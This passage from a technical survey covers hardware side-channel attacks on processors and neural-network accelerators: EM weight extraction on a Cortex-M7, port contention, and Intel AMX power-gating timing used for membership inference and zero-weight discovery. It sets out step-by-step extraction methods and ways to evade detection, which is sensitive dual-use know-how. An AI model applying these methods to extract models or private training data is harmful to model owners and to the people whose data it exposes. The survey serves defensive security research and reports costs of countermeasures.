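| A series of independent multiplications has a CPI of 1 | The multiplier can accept a new multiplication every cycle |

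Here the attacker uses timing to learn about the processor's design rather than the victim's data, and can do this in advance on another copy of the chip.

### Leakage that the assembly code does not show

Barenghi and Pelosi then tested which parts of the pipeline leaked. They ran sequences of two to four instructions on random values and recorded the signal with a small loop of cable placed near a capacitor on the chip's power supply. Each test used 100,000 traces, each averaged over 16 runs on the same values.

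Take two additions, A = B + C followed by D = E + F, where each letter is a different register. In the assembly code, the human-readable form of the processor's instructions, these have nothing in common. When the core issued them one after the other, however, the signal depended on three Hamming distances:

- between B and E, the first inputs
- between C and F, the second inputs
- between A and D, the results

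The values interacted in shared buffers even though the program never combined them. When the second addition used a constant, the core issued both additions together, and the leakage between their inputs disappeared.

The unit that reads and writes memory also leaked the Hamming distance between successive values. This happened even when a program loaded a single byte, because the hardware fetched the whole 32-bit word around it. Another buffer, which extracts the requested byte, kept its old contents while the processor loaded full words, so two bytes could leak their Hamming distance even with a full-word load between them.

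This is a serious problem for masking, a common defence that splits each secret into random parts called shares. To hide 1011 0010, a program might choose the random mask 0110 1100 and store 1101 1110, which has a 1 wherever the secret and the mask differ. Neither share alone reveals the secret. But if one replaces the other in a buffer, the bits that flip are the 1s of the secret, and the probe records the secret's Hamming weight, 4.

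A programmer might try to prevent this by placing an unrelated instruction between the instructions that process the two shares. On a dual-issue core, this can fail, as in the example above. If the core pairs the unrelated instruction with the one that processes the first share, the second share follows the first through the same pipe. Swapping the two inputs of an addition can also create a leak, because it changes which values use the same buffer.

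On the Cortex-A7, "nop" instructions, which perform no operation, appeared to reset some buffers to zero, so the next value to arrive leaked its Hamming weight. Dual issue can also help a defender who knows the pairing rules, since the core can process two shares in parallel without one replacing the other.

An ordinary neural network has no shares to recombine, so these effects mainly change what an attacker must predict. *Double Strike*, which a later section covers, reports a related effect in which a weight leaks one multiply-accumulate (MAC) operation later than expected.

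Barenghi and Pelosi checked their model by attacking the AES cipher on the same board. The chip ran Ubuntu Linux and a web server that handled 1,000 requests per second, which kept both cores fully busy. They predicted the Hamming distance between two bytes that the program stored one after the other, and distinguished the correct key with more than 99% confidence. They report using 100 traces, each averaged over 16 runs. The 100 is probably a misprint, because the correlations in their graph are only about 0.02, far too small to detect with 100 traces, and their other tests used 100,000.

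### The Cortex-M4 and Cortex-M7

Small devices that run neural networks often use microcontrollers, which combine a simple processor and memory on one chip. *Exploring Cortex-M Microarchitectural Side Channel Information Leakage* (Barenghi, Breveglieri and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to two of them. The Cortex-M4 issues one instruction at a time, while the Cortex-M7 issues up to two. They are useful to compare because both run the same instruction set.

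On the M4, the buffer that feeds the execution units leaked the Hamming distance between inputs of successive instructions, as expected with single issue. The distance between successive results did not leak, because the M4's short pipeline has no separate buffer for results.

To test the M7, Barenghi and colleagues ran two pairs of instructions in succession and recorded a million traces. The inputs of each instruction in the second pair leaked clearly in combination with those of the instruction in the same position in the first pair. The third instruction therefore leaked together with the first, not with the second, which comes just before it in the program. The worked example shows the same pattern with multiplications instead of simple instructions.

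The results of the instructions followed the same pattern. They leaked clearly from the first pipe and much less from the second, where the leakage was still about three times the threshold for a chance result. Barenghi and colleagues also found a small correlation between two values in different pipes, which persisted even when the processor was executing only nops, so the separation between the pipes may be incomplete.

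The M7 has one unit for whole-number multiplication, but can pair a multiplication with most other arithmetic or with a load. The order in which the compiler places the loads, multiplications and additions in a neural network's inner loop would therefore affect which values interact in the processor. Barenghi and colleagues did not test floating-point instructions, which they considered less important for encryption. This is a significant gap for neural networks because many use floating-point weights.

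They also recovered AES keys from both chips with fewer than 18,000 traces. The M7's second pipe evidently did not prevent the attack, but the two experiments don't precisely measure how much it helped or hindered the attacker.

### Weights from a Cortex-M7

*A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that recovered weights from small neural networks on a Cortex-M7. The researchers measured the chip's EM emissions with a probe, without opening its package. The attacker knew the network's structure and number format, could choose its inputs, and had a similar device for learning when each computation took place.

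Several choices made the measurements easier. The processor ran at 25 MHz, a low speed for this kind of chip, and each trace was the average of 50 runs. Joud and colleagues wrote the inference program themselves and turned off the compiler's optimisations (gcc's O0 setting). Without optimisation, the program wrote the result of every multiplication or addition to memory, which gave the probe a clear signal. An optimised program would keep many of these results in registers.

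The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each has 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent (which sets the scale) and 23 for its mantissa (which gives the digits). Testing all 2³² possibilities for every weight would take too long, so the attack narrows the range in steps:

1. The attacker tests combinations of the exponent and the top 8 bits of the mantissa, at most 65,536 in total, and discards unlikely weights.
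2. The attacker runs CPA on the remaining guesses, using the Hamming weight of the product of weight and input. The best few guesses go forward.
3. The attacker tests evenly spaced values in a narrow range around each of these guesses, keeps the best again, and repeats the process with a narrower range.

In the simulations, the search began with a range of 0 to 5 and kept five guesses at each stage. The range around each guess then narrowed to widths of 0.05, 0.001 and 0.00002.

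A neuron adds its products together, so the attacker recovers its weights in order. Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can calculate the first product and predict the running total for each guess at the second weight. The attacker then repeats this for the neuron's remaining weights and for later layers. A large error in one weight makes every later prediction less accurate.

A weight's sign has to be recovered separately. After the first layer, a network that uses ReLU passes on only zero or positive numbers, so a negative weight always gives a negative product or zero. Guessing the wrong sign then changes the predicted Hamming weight by the same amount in almost every trace, which has no effect on the correlation. Joud and colleagues checked whether adding a product increased or decreased the magnitude of the running total. From this they could tell whether two weights had the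 same sign or opposite signs, and they used the output of the ReLU to determine the actual signs.

The attack on the real chip gave these results:

| Target | Weights | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplication | 1 | 0.00000004 |
| One neuron, positive weights | 4 | At most 0.0000004 |
| One neuron, positive and negative weights | 4 | At most 0.0000003, all signs correct |
| One layer of five neurons, positive and negative weights | 20 | Average 0.000001, all signs correct |
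| Five layers, positive weights | 64 | 61 below 0.0000001, worst 0.000007 |

The smallest errors are close to the limit of the number format, whose values are about 0.00000006 apart between 0.5 and 1. By comparison, CSI NN aimed to recover weights to within 0.01. Recovering the single weight took 3,000 averaged traces, or 150,000 runs.

The five-layer network was built for the test, had never been trained and had no biases, the constants that a neuron normally adds to its weighted sum. Recovering biases remains the main unsolved problem in this attack. A neuron adds its bias without multiplying it by the input, so changing the input does not change the bias's contribution. If the weighted sum is much larger than the bias, floating-point rounding can also remove most of the bias's digits.

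Joud and colleagues tried to recover biases in simulation, assuming that the program added the bias last. Among values whose sign they recovered correctly, they found 96.8% of the weights to within 0.001 but only 35.8% of the biases. Some programs instead start the running total at the bias, and the attacker would then need the bias before recovering the first weight. A complete network usually has biases in most layers, so the published method could not copy such a network exactly.

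The study does not isolate the effect of dual issue, which Joud and colleagues do not discuss, and they had no single-issue processor for comparison. Their attack also depends less on pairing than the examples above, because it predicts the Hamming weight of a stored result and does not require the value that the result replaced. The unoptimised code probably also gave the core fewer chances to pair instructions, since many steps had to wait for the previous one. The experiment shows that an attacker can recover weights from a dual-issue processor under favourable conditions. A direct test would run the same network on the M7 with and without pairing.

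### Out-of-order processors

Larger processors go beyond dual issue by executing instructions out of order. They can start any instruction whose inputs are ready, even if earlier ones are still waiting. The compiler then no longer determines which values are next to each other, and the execution order can change between runs.

Boyapally, Jap and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check on Side-Channels*, attacked AES on an out-of-order Arm Cortex-A72. They found that basic methods failed but deep learning could recover the key. The processor was in a Raspberry Pi 4B running Linux, and its four cores can run at up to 1.8 GHz (Boyapally, Jap and colleagues, 2025, *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*).

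An earlier version of the paper, Bhasin, Boyapally and Jap's *Reality Check on Side-Channels*, describes the difficulties in more detail. The same short operation took a different amount of time in each run, so the useful part of the signal appeared at different points in the traces. The team removed the chip's metal cover to get the probe closer and kept only traces with similar timing, discarding more than 80% of them. CPA still failed with about 300,000 of the selected traces. It also failed against a masked version of AES, even when the team gave the attacker the random masks.

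A standard statistical test had found leakage in these traces, but it indicated even stronger leakage while the program was asleep. The test was evidently detecting other activity on the chip, so a positive result of this kind is poor evidence that an attacker can recover a secret.

The team then trained convolutional neural networks on traces with known keys. These networks can recognise a pattern even if it moves, which makes them less sensitive to changes in timing. For each set of traces, the team trained 100 networks with randomly chosen settings and used the best one:

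| Target | Traces needed to recover one key byte |
|---|---|
| One AES step, same key in training and attack | 6,132 |
| One AES step, random keys in training | 9,279 |
| Masked AES step, same key | 92,670 |
| Masked AES step, random keys | 75,647 |
| Complete AES, without selecting traces | 46,061 |

These totals do not include the 100,000 to 400,000 traces used for training. For the masked versions and for complete AES, only one of the 100 networks succeeded.

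CPA worked on the Cortex-A7 but failed on the A72, although both chips ran Linux. Out-of-order execution may not explain the difference, because the A7 experiment used a fixed clock of 120 MHz and averaged 16 runs for each trace. Bhasin and colleagues attributed the failure on the A72 to noise, changes in timing and the operating system, and did not test the effect of out-of-order execution separately. An attacker who could slow the A72 down and average its signal might have more success with CPA.

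*Masking Out of Order* (Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from measurements of power leakage on out-of-order cores. These cores assign values to physical registers while the program runs, so one share of a masked value can overwrite another even if the programmer has kept them in separate registers. Instructions that run at the same time can also affect each other's power consumption, and the processor selects these instructions during execution. Desmet and colleagues used such effects to break a masked encryption program that was secure in theory. They also found that changing the clock frequency significantly changed the leakage, so a program that passes a test at one speed may fail at another.

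*Full Key Recovery of Masked PRESENT on an Out-of-Order RISC-V Processor* (Chowdhury, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) recovered the whole key of another masked cipher. Out-of-order execution therefore makes leakage harder to predict but does not remove it. None of these studies attacked a neural network. A network's weights would probably be harder to recover from an A72 than from the slowed-down M7, but the AES results do not show how much harder.

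### Two programs and one set of execution ports

To exploit the second kind of leakage, an attacker only needs to run a program on the victim's core. The attack relies on simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two threads at once. The threads share execution units, which the processor reaches through a small number of ports. Each port can start one operation per cycle. On Intel's Skylake processors, four ports handle arithmetic and branches and four handle memory access.

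The blog post *SMoTherSpectre* (Bhattacharyya, Sandulescu and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of port contention. An attacker runs 20 instructions that can only use port 1, which takes 20 cycles if the port is free. If the victim sends one instruction to port 1 in that time, the attacker needs 21 cycles. The attacker learns from the delay that the victim used the port.

*SMoTherSpectre* (Bhattacharyya, Sorniotti and colleagues, 2019) reports measurements on an Intel Core i7-6700K. The attacker timed 1,200 shift instructions, which can use port 0 or port 6. They took an average of 674 cycles when the other thread used only port 1, and 1,214 cycles when that thread ran shifts too. These times are close to the minimum, since two ports need at least 600 cycles to run 1,200 shifts and 1,200 cycles to run 2,400.

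Short victim sequences are harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried to tell two kinds of victim instruction apart using attacker sequences of different lengths. With one victim instruction, 48% of the combinations showed a significant difference in time. This rose to 83% with four instructions and 100% with 32.

The full SMoTherSpectre attack combines port contention with speculative execution, in which a processor starts work on what it guesses the program will do next and discards that work if the guess was wrong. The attacker manipulates this guess so that the victim briefly runs code that takes one of two branches depending on a secret. The branches use different ports, so the attacker can tell which branch ran and learn one bit of the secret. In a demonstration, the attacker inferred the bit correctly 60% of the time from one measurement and 98% of the time from nine. Unlike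 earlier attacks of this kind, SMoTherSpectre does not need to leak the secret through the cache.

*PortPrint* (Hornetz and Schwarz, 2025) uses port contention to identify whole programs. The attacker repeatedly times a block of instructions that uses one port while the victim runs, then does the same for other ports. This gives a profile of how busy each port was over time, which a classifier compares with profiles of known programs.

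The tests covered 17 versions of common encryption and hashing functions on two Intel processors and one AMD processor. The classifier's average F1 score, which reflects both missed and false identifications, was above 99% on all three. The method also worked when the processor encrypted the victim's memory or prevented other programs from reading the victim's code, because these protections do not change which ports the instructions use.

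The classifier was less successful when two programs used the ports in nearly the same way. Hornetz and Schwarz tried to identify which security settings were active in Xen, software that runs virtual machines. The classifier was right in all 256 tests with every setting off, but in only 146 of 256 with one particular setting off and the rest on, even after averaging 32 recordings for each test.

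### Port contention and neural networks

No published attack appears to have used port contention to extract a neural network, but the method should be able to reveal some of a model's structure. A convolutional layer mostly multiplies and adds, while a max-pooling layer compares numbers, so the two should use the ports differently. A profile of port use might also identify the mathematics library. Two convolutional layers of different sizes would be harder to tell apart, because they run much the same instructions for different lengths of time.

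The weights would normally remain hidden, as they do in cache attacks, because the ports an instruction uses depend mainly on its type and not on the numbers it processes. Code that skips multiplications by zero would be an exception.

Practical difficulties may explain the lack of attacks. PortPrint needs the victim to repeat the same work many times, and the attacker must know when each repetition starts to within about 100 cycles. Its profiles of encryption functions covered 80,000 cycles. The convolutional layer used as an example for *Cache Telepathy* needs about 231 million MACs, which would take more than 14 million cycles on a core that performs 16 MACs per cycle. An attacker would need much longer recordings for a whole network, though they could probably be less detailed.

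The attacker must also share a physical core with the victim, whereas attacks through the last-level cache recover model structure without sharing a core. Port contention would be more useful against a network whose memory accesses are well protected but whose instructions still differ from layer to layer.

Turning off SMT blocks both SMoTherSpectre and PortPrint but reduces performance. A less drastic option is to let only mutually trusted threads share a core. Rokicki, Maurice and Schwarz (2022), in *CPU Port Contention Without SMT*, found that carefully chosen instructions can also compete for ports within a single thread. This makes port contention measurable on processors without SMT but does not by itself let one program monitor another on the same core.

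## Timing of Intel's on-core matrix unit

The matrix unit in Intel's recent server processors can reveal whether a program used it recently, because the processor switches the unit off when it is idle and needs time to switch it on again. In 2025, a group at North Carolina State University used this delay in two attacks on neural networks. GATEBLEED detects how much of a network ran, which can show whether an example was in the training data. THOR finds which of a network's weights are zero.

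### A multiplier that switches off in stages

Intel introduced Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) with the fourth generation of its Xeon Scalable processors. AMX adds a matrix multiplier to each core and instructions to control it. A program loads blocks of two matrices into 1 KB registers called tiles. One instruction then multiplies the tiles and adds the result to a third tile. With 8-bit numbers, the unit can perform 1,024 MACs per cycle. At that rate, the convolutional layer used as an example for *Cache Telepathy* would take about 226,000 cycles, compared with more than 14 million at 16 MACs per cycle.

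Power gating saves the energy that such a large circuit would use while idle, but the unit can't work again until its voltage has settled. As a compromise, the unit switches off in stages. After a short pause only part of it is off, so it can restart quickly. A longer pause saves more power but makes the restart slower.

Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, measured this delay on an Intel Xeon Gold 5420+. They ran one AMX multiplication, waited, and timed another. As they lengthened the wait, the time rose in steps:

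| State of the unit | Time for one multiplication | Approximate time at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50 cycles | 0.025 µs |
| Cold 1 | 600 cycles | 0.3 µs |
| Cold 2 | 6,000 cycles | 3 µs |
| Cold 3 | 9,000 cycles | 4.5 µs |
| Cold 4 | 20,000 cycles | 10 µs |

*Exploiting Intel AMX Power Gating* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier letter by the same group, allows about 20 milliseconds for the unit to reach its coldest state. A single multiplication makes it warm again.

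Intel had not documented these stages, so the group tested other explanations. The stages remained when the group fixed the clock speed, changed the power limit or turned off the prefetchers. One of the core's sleep settings changed some of the delays but did not remove them. The cache could not be responsible, because the timed instruction reads only tiles. The processor's total power also fell in steps, from 142.08 watts with the units warm to 138.49 watts in the coldest state. This is good evidence for power gating, although the drop is only about 2.5%.

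### How the delay reveals what a model did

In the main version of GATEBLEED, the attacker runs an ordinary program on the same core as the model, and the operating system switches between the two:

1. The attacker sends the model an input.
2. The model runs for a while, with or without using AMX.
3. The attacker's program runs one AMX multiplication and times it. A fast result means that the model has just used the unit, and a slow one means that the unit has been idle.
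4. The attacker repeats the measurement as the model continues.

*GATEBLEED*, a 2026 follow-up article by Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, gives a simplified example with five measurements. If the model runs all its layers, each measurement takes 50 cycles. If it stops using AMX after the second measurement, the last three take 20,000 cycles each.

This reveals private information only if the model's use of AMX depends on that information. Many networks do the same multiplications for every input of a given size, but some models skip work when they can:

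- **Early exits.** The model checks its confidence partway through and skips the remaining layers if it is already sure of the answer.
- **Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each input or token. It might use only two of 16 experts at a time, and the choice depends on the content.
- **Cache reuse.** A language model can store intermediate results for text it has already processed. If a new prompt begins with the same text, the model reuses these results instead of computing them with AMX. The timing could therefore show that someone had sent that text before.

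Kalyanapu and colleagues searched popular machine-learning software and listed 20 places where the use of AMX could depend on such a decision. They built attacks for only some of them, and none of the reported results involves cache reuse. According to the 2026 article, such code is necessary for an attack but not sufficient.

### Finding out what was in the training data

Membership inference means learning whether a particular example was in a model's training data. This can reveal sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, anyone whose record was in the data probably has that disease. A copyright owner could also use membership as evidence that a company trained a model on its work.

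Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so many attacks that try to identify training examples use the model's confidence scores. A service can block these attacks by returning only the answer. But in a model with early exits, confidence also determines how many layers run, which affects the running time. The model's owner can hide this difference by adding dummy instructions after an early exit. Ordinary dummy instructions do not use AMX, however, so the unit still powers down and GATEBLEED still works.

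The group first tested the attack on a small six-layer image classifier that was trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits and could exit after the second layer. Over 20,000 trials, the attacker correctly detected whether the classifier had exited early 99.72% of the time. The attack was less reliable when an early exit skipped fewer layers. Its score fell from 1.0 with four skipped layers to 0.85 with two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

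Kalyanapu and colleagues also report 99% accuracy for membership inference on this classifier. The detailed results in the 2025 paper cover only the detection of early exits, so it is unclear how they obtained this figure. A well-trained digit classifier is normally almost as confident about new digits as about those in its training data, so an early exit would be weak evidence that a digit was in the training data.

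The Transformer experiment is better documented. The model had 24 layers and could exit early, after the twelfth. Its training set had 784 English sentences and its test set had another 300. The attacker identified 78% of the training sentences and wrongly flagged 16% of the others as training sentences, an overall accuracy of 81%. In a separate test, the attacker detected early exits in a Transformer with 100% accuracy, so the errors in identifying training sentences probably arose because the model was unsure about some of them and confident about some new sentences.

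These error rates would be a problem for an attacker if few of the candidate records were in the training data. If only 10 out of 1,000 were, the attacker would flag about eight of them, but would also wrongly flag about 158 of the others.

The model was also very small. Its published settings give only about 9 million weights outside the embedding table, although a summary table in the 2026 article lists billions. A model can memorise much of a set of 784 sentences, which makes those sentences easier to distinguish from new ones. Large language models train on far more text, and usually only a few times on each passage, so their early exits would probably reveal less about whether a passage was in the training data.

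### Identifying the expert

For the mixture-of-experts test, Kalyanapu and colleagues built a Transformer with one large and one small expert. The large expert had 24 layers and the small one between 10 and 22. The large expert used AMX for longer, so the attacker saw more fast measurements when it ran. The accuracy depended on the difference in size:

| Difference in layers | Correct identifications |
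|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% |
| 7 | 98% |
| 6 | 96% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 46% |

With two experts to choose from, 46% is no better than guessing. This is a serious limitation because many mixture-of-experts models use experts of equal size. The group says its design mirrors the language model Mixtral, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size, and each is part of a single layer instead of a stack of layers. The experiment shows that the attack can distinguish a long computation from a short one, but not that an attacker could tell which of Mixtral's experts had processed a token.

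### Access and detection

The local attack needs no administrator rights, shared memory or model outputs. The attacker must be able to query the model and run AMX instructions on the same core as the model. Turning off simultaneous multithreading prevents attacks that use port contention but not this one, because the attacker's program and the model take turns on the core. But each core has its own AMX unit, so a cloud provider could block the local attack by reserving whole cores for each customer.

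An attacker can also time a model's responses over a network. The Transformer's total running time differed by about 500,000 cycles between members and non-members. Most of this probably came from skipped layers, since waking the AMX unit takes at most about 20,000 cycles. The dummy instructions described above would hide the part of the difference caused by waking the unit.

Some security tools look for attacks in the processor's hardware counters. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested three detectors, EVAX, PerSpectron and RHMD, after retraining them on examples of GATEBLEED. They detected it only 6–10% of the time, compared with 63–100% for five other attacks. The group gives several reasons:

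- The attacker resets the AMX unit just by waiting, whereas many cache attacks must repeatedly flush or evict data.
- The delay is so large that the attacker needs few repetitions.
- Each measurement uses one ordinary multiplication, which looks like normal machine-learning work.
- The processor has only one counter for AMX activity, and adding it to the detectors did not help.

These figures may not apply to every version of the attack. The earlier letter describes retraining the same detectors on NetLoki, a remote attack that uses the AMX delay to read a server's memory. The attacker tricks the server into speculatively running an AMX multiplication only if a secret bit has a certain value, then times a later response. NetLoki leaked one bit every 15 seconds over a busy university network. The server must already contain suitable code, and the group had not found any in real software.

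### Finding zero weights with THOR

GATEBLEED reveals whether a program used AMX, but not the numbers it multiplied. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that the time AMX takes to multiply also depends on how many of those numbers are zero. On average, 1,000 multiplications took 54,005 cycles when none of the numbers were zero, 45,953 when half were and 38,747 when all were.

They used this to find the zeros among the 64 weights of a single-layer network. The attacker runs a program on the same server, possibly on a different core, and times the network's responses to chosen inputs:

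1. The attacker times an input of all zeros and one with no zeros, and uses the difference to set a threshold.
2. The attacker creates a random pattern of zero and nonzero inputs, and a second pattern with the two reversed.
3. The attacker times both and, if the difference exceeds the threshold, keeps the slower pattern.
4. For each position in the kept pattern, the attacker records whether the input was zero or nonzero.
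5. After many rounds, the attacker compares the two counts for each position.

A nonzero input takes longer only if its weight is also nonzero. Positions with nonzero weights are therefore more likely to have nonzero inputs in the slower pattern. If a network has the weights 7, 0, 3 and 2, and the slower pattern is always the one with more nonzero products, the attacker keeps eight of the 16 possible patterns. The positions of the weights 7, 3 and 2 each have a nonzero input in six of these and a zero in two, a ratio of 3. The zero weight's position has four of each, a ratio of 1.

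The attack correctly identified 60% of the 64 weights as zero or nonzero after five minutes, and all of them after 50 minutes. At the same rate, the 294,912 weights of the example convolutional layer would take 160 days, and each weight would have less effect on the total computation time. THOR does not reveal the values of the nonzero weights.

### Do the two explanations agree?

Dizani and colleagues suggested that AMX may skip multiplications by zero. They also found signs that the unit has its own clock, which speeds up gradually after a pause. With the core fixed at 2 GHz, the unit appeared to run at 1 GHz and then 1.3 GHz before reaching 2 GHz. The time this took depended on the numbers being multiplied.

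In the GATEBLEED experiments, the same five stages appeared whatever the numbers were. The numbers could still slightly change the timing within a stage, so this result is consistent with THOR. In their letter on power gating, Kalyanapu and colleagues report a small effect of this kind in the deep sleep states. The effect disappeared as the unit warmed up. Dizani and colleagues likewise could measure the effect clearly only when the unit was cold.

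That makes zero-skipping a less convincing explanation, because a multiplier that skipped zeros should also save time when warm. The gradual change in clock speed fits better. The difference between no zeros and all zeros was about 15,000 cycles, less than the delay of a single restart from the coldest state, so almost all of it could arise while the unit is warming up. Intel has not published an explanation that settles the question.

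### The cost of hiding the delay

One defence is to keep the AMX unit in a single state, so that its timing no longer depends on when a program last used it. Another is for the operating system to switch the unit off whenever it changes from one program to another, so that the attacker always finds it cold. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured the overhead:

| Defence | Extra power | Extra running time |
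|---|---|---|
| Always warm | Up to 12% | None |
| Always in state Cold 1 | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Always in state Cold 2 | 5% | 11.1% |
| Always in state Cold 4 | None | 35% |
| Reset when changing programs, fewer than 10 times per second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Reset when changing programs, about 1,000 times per second | 11.6% | 30% |

The 35% figure must come from a workload that rarely uses AMX. A program that mostly multiplies matrices would become hundreds of times slower if every 50-cycle multiplication took 20,000 cycles.

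The group recommends resetting the unit between programs because this has little overhead at normal switching rates. Resetting stops the local attacks on models but not NetLoki, which doesn't depend on switching programs. It would probably not stop THOR either, since THOR works when the unit is cold. Keeping the unit warm should stop all of these attacks. The letter estimates that this requires using AMX at least 6% of the time.

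Developers could also change the model's code to run every expert and discard the unneeded results. This would hide the router's choice, but a model that normally uses two of 16 experts would do eight times as much expert work. A compiler could instead add dummy AMX multiplications to the shorter path, which would keep the unit warm after an early exit.

### Intel's response

The group reported the power-gating delay to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024, and THOR in May 2024. Intel confirmed both findings and completed a security investigation of the first, but the papers do not mention a fix from Intel. A May 2026 version of Intel's public list of outside security research includes neither attack. One of GATEBLEED's authors worked at Intel Labs, which helped fund the project, according to NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025).

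In June 2024, Lenovo released a firmware update for the test server that removed the two coldest states. The letter describes the resulting protection as inadvertent. The *GateBleed* slides explain that the update stops the remote memory attack, because network noise hides the shorter delays, but does not stop the attacks on AI models. A newer version of Red Hat's Linux has the same effect. Dizani and colleagues found that THOR still worked after the firmware update, so it evidently does not need those states.

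The problem may also affect other hardware. NC State's *Gatebleed* (2025) reports similar power-gating patterns in preliminary tests of Nvidia's A100 GPU, but does not describe an attack on it.

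## Contention and memory traffic on GPUs and dedicated accelerators

GPUs and dedicated accelerators have far too little on-chip memory to hold most networks, so during inference they repeatedly fetch weights and intermediate results from separate memory chips and write new results back. An attacker who can watch this traffic, or whose own program slows down because of it, can learn much of a model's structure.

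The survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) sorts attackers on dedicated accelerators by what they can access. Some can access only the memory chips and the wires leading to them, while others can access circuits inside the accelerator or plant a hidden malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, during the chip's design or manufacture. On a shared GPU, the attacker can also be another program.

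### Layer sizes from encrypted memory traffic

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks*, attacked an accelerator that encrypts everything it stores in external memory. Encryption hides the contents, but the memory chip still has to receive the address of each read and write. The attacker has physical access to the device, probes the wires between the accelerator and the memory chip, and records the address and time of each access and whether it was a read or a write. The attacker can also choose the network's inputs.

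Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), describe the attack in three steps. (Liu and Srivastava went on to develop GANRED.)

1. The attacker finds where each layer begins. The accelerator writes a layer's output to memory and then reads it back as the next layer's input, so the first read from a newly written address marks a new layer.
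2. The attacker counts the different addresses used in each layer. The accelerator only reads weights and never writes them, which distinguishes them from inputs and outputs.
3. The attacker lists every structure that fits these counts, trains each one, and keeps the most accurate.

Hua and colleagues applied the attack to networks including AlexNet and SqueezeNet. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) reports that the attack left 24 possible structures for AlexNet and six for the much smaller LeNet.

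### From bytes to dimensions

AlexNet's second convolutional layer shows how this works. Its input has 27 × 27 points and 96 channels. If each number takes one byte, the attacker counts:

| Traffic | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Input read | 69,984 |
| Weights read | 614,400 |
| Output written | 43,264 |

Suppose the attacker already knows the input's dimensions from the previous layer. Let f be the width of the filters, K their number and w the width of the output. The weights and output then give two equations:

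f² × 96 × K = 614,400

w² × K = 43,264

The first simplifies to f² × K = 6,400. Dividing the second by this gives w² / f² = 6.76, so w = 2.6 × f. The output width must be a whole number, so f must be a multiple of 5. Liu and colleagues also assume that a filter is at most half as wide as the input, which leaves two possibilities:

| Filter width | Number of filters | Output width |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 256 | 13 |
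| 10 | 64 | 26 |

Doubling both widths and dividing the number of filters by four leaves the byte counts unchanged, so traffic alone cannot distinguish 5 × 5 filters from 10 × 10 filters. However, 10 × 10 filters would be unusual, and the correct size is 5 × 5.

The attacker still has to work out how an input 27 points wide became an output 13 points wide. The filters might move two points at a time, with a border of one point, since (27 + 2 − 5) / 2 + 1 = 13. Or they might move one point at a time, with a border of two points, giving an output 27 points wide that a pooling layer then reduces to 13. The accelerator pools the output before writing anything to external memory, so the attacker never sees the intermediate size.

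*Cache Telepathy* had the same difficulty, but here running time can help, and Hua and colleagues also used it. The version with pooling, which AlexNet uses, takes about 448 million MACs, while the version with a stride of 2 takes about 104 million. Timing would be much less useful for ruling out the 10 × 10 filters, because they need about 415 million MACs with a stride of 1.

### How skipped zeros expose the weights

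The cache attacks on GEMM could not reveal weights, but memory traffic can if an accelerator saves bandwidth by storing only the nonzero values. After ReLU, only the positive results are nonzero, so the amount of data the accelerator writes shows how many there were, even if the data is encrypted.

*DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) explains how Hua and colleagues used this to recover information about the weights. Suppose the attacker sends an image that is zero except at one point, which has the value x. When the filter applies a weight w to this point, the output before ReLU is w × x + b, where b is the filter's bias. The attacker raises x until the output after ReLU changes from zero to nonzero. At that moment w × x + b = 0, so w = −b / x.

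If the bias b is −0.6, for example, a weight of 0.3 produces a nonzero output once x passes 2, and a weight of 0.2 does so once x passes 3. Without knowing b, the attacker learns that the weights are −b/2 and −b/3, a ratio of 3 to 2. Repeating this gives all the filter's weights as multiples of the unknown bias. THOR found only which weights were zero.

The method requires an accelerator that skips zeros and an attacker who can choose inputs precisely. It is presumably easiest to apply to the first layer, where the attacker controls the input directly.

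Skipped work can expose a network's output through memory traffic as well as running time. Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) showed the leak through memory traffic in *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, for networks that skip unimportant computations as they run.

### Traffic inside the accelerator

Weerasena and Mishra studied an attacker who can see inside a dataflow accelerator. In this type of chip, a buffer supplies data to a grid of processing elements, which can also pass data directly to their neighbours. To save energy, the grid uses each number as often as possible before fetching another. In a weight-stationary design, each element holds one weight and applies it to many inputs. In an output-stationary design, each element holds a running total until one output value is complete.

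The attacker counts the weights, inputs and outputs that pass between the buffer and the grid in each clock cycle. This requires a hardware Trojan, microscopic probes on the chip's internal wires, or compromised firmware that can read performance counters. The attacker must also know the size of the grid, how it divides up the work, and the dimensions of the network's first input.

Take the same AlexNet layer on a weight-stationary grid with four rows of 12 elements. The grid again reads 614,400 weights in total, which fits filter widths of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and several larger values. The traffic in individual cycles gives further clues:

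- In the first cycle, the grid reads 40 weights and 10 inputs. All four rows share the inputs, so each row is using ten of its 12 elements. The design never splits a filter row that would fit in the grid, so ten must be a multiple of the filter width. This rules out 4 and 8.
- The grid takes 27 cycles to complete one row of the output, so the output is 27 points wide.
- In the second cycle, each grid row needs only two new inputs, because neighbouring elements pass on the other eight. If the filters are 5 points wide, the ten elements cover two input channels, so each channel needs one new input and the stride is 1. A width of 2 would give a fractional stride, and widths of 10 or more would give a fractional border.

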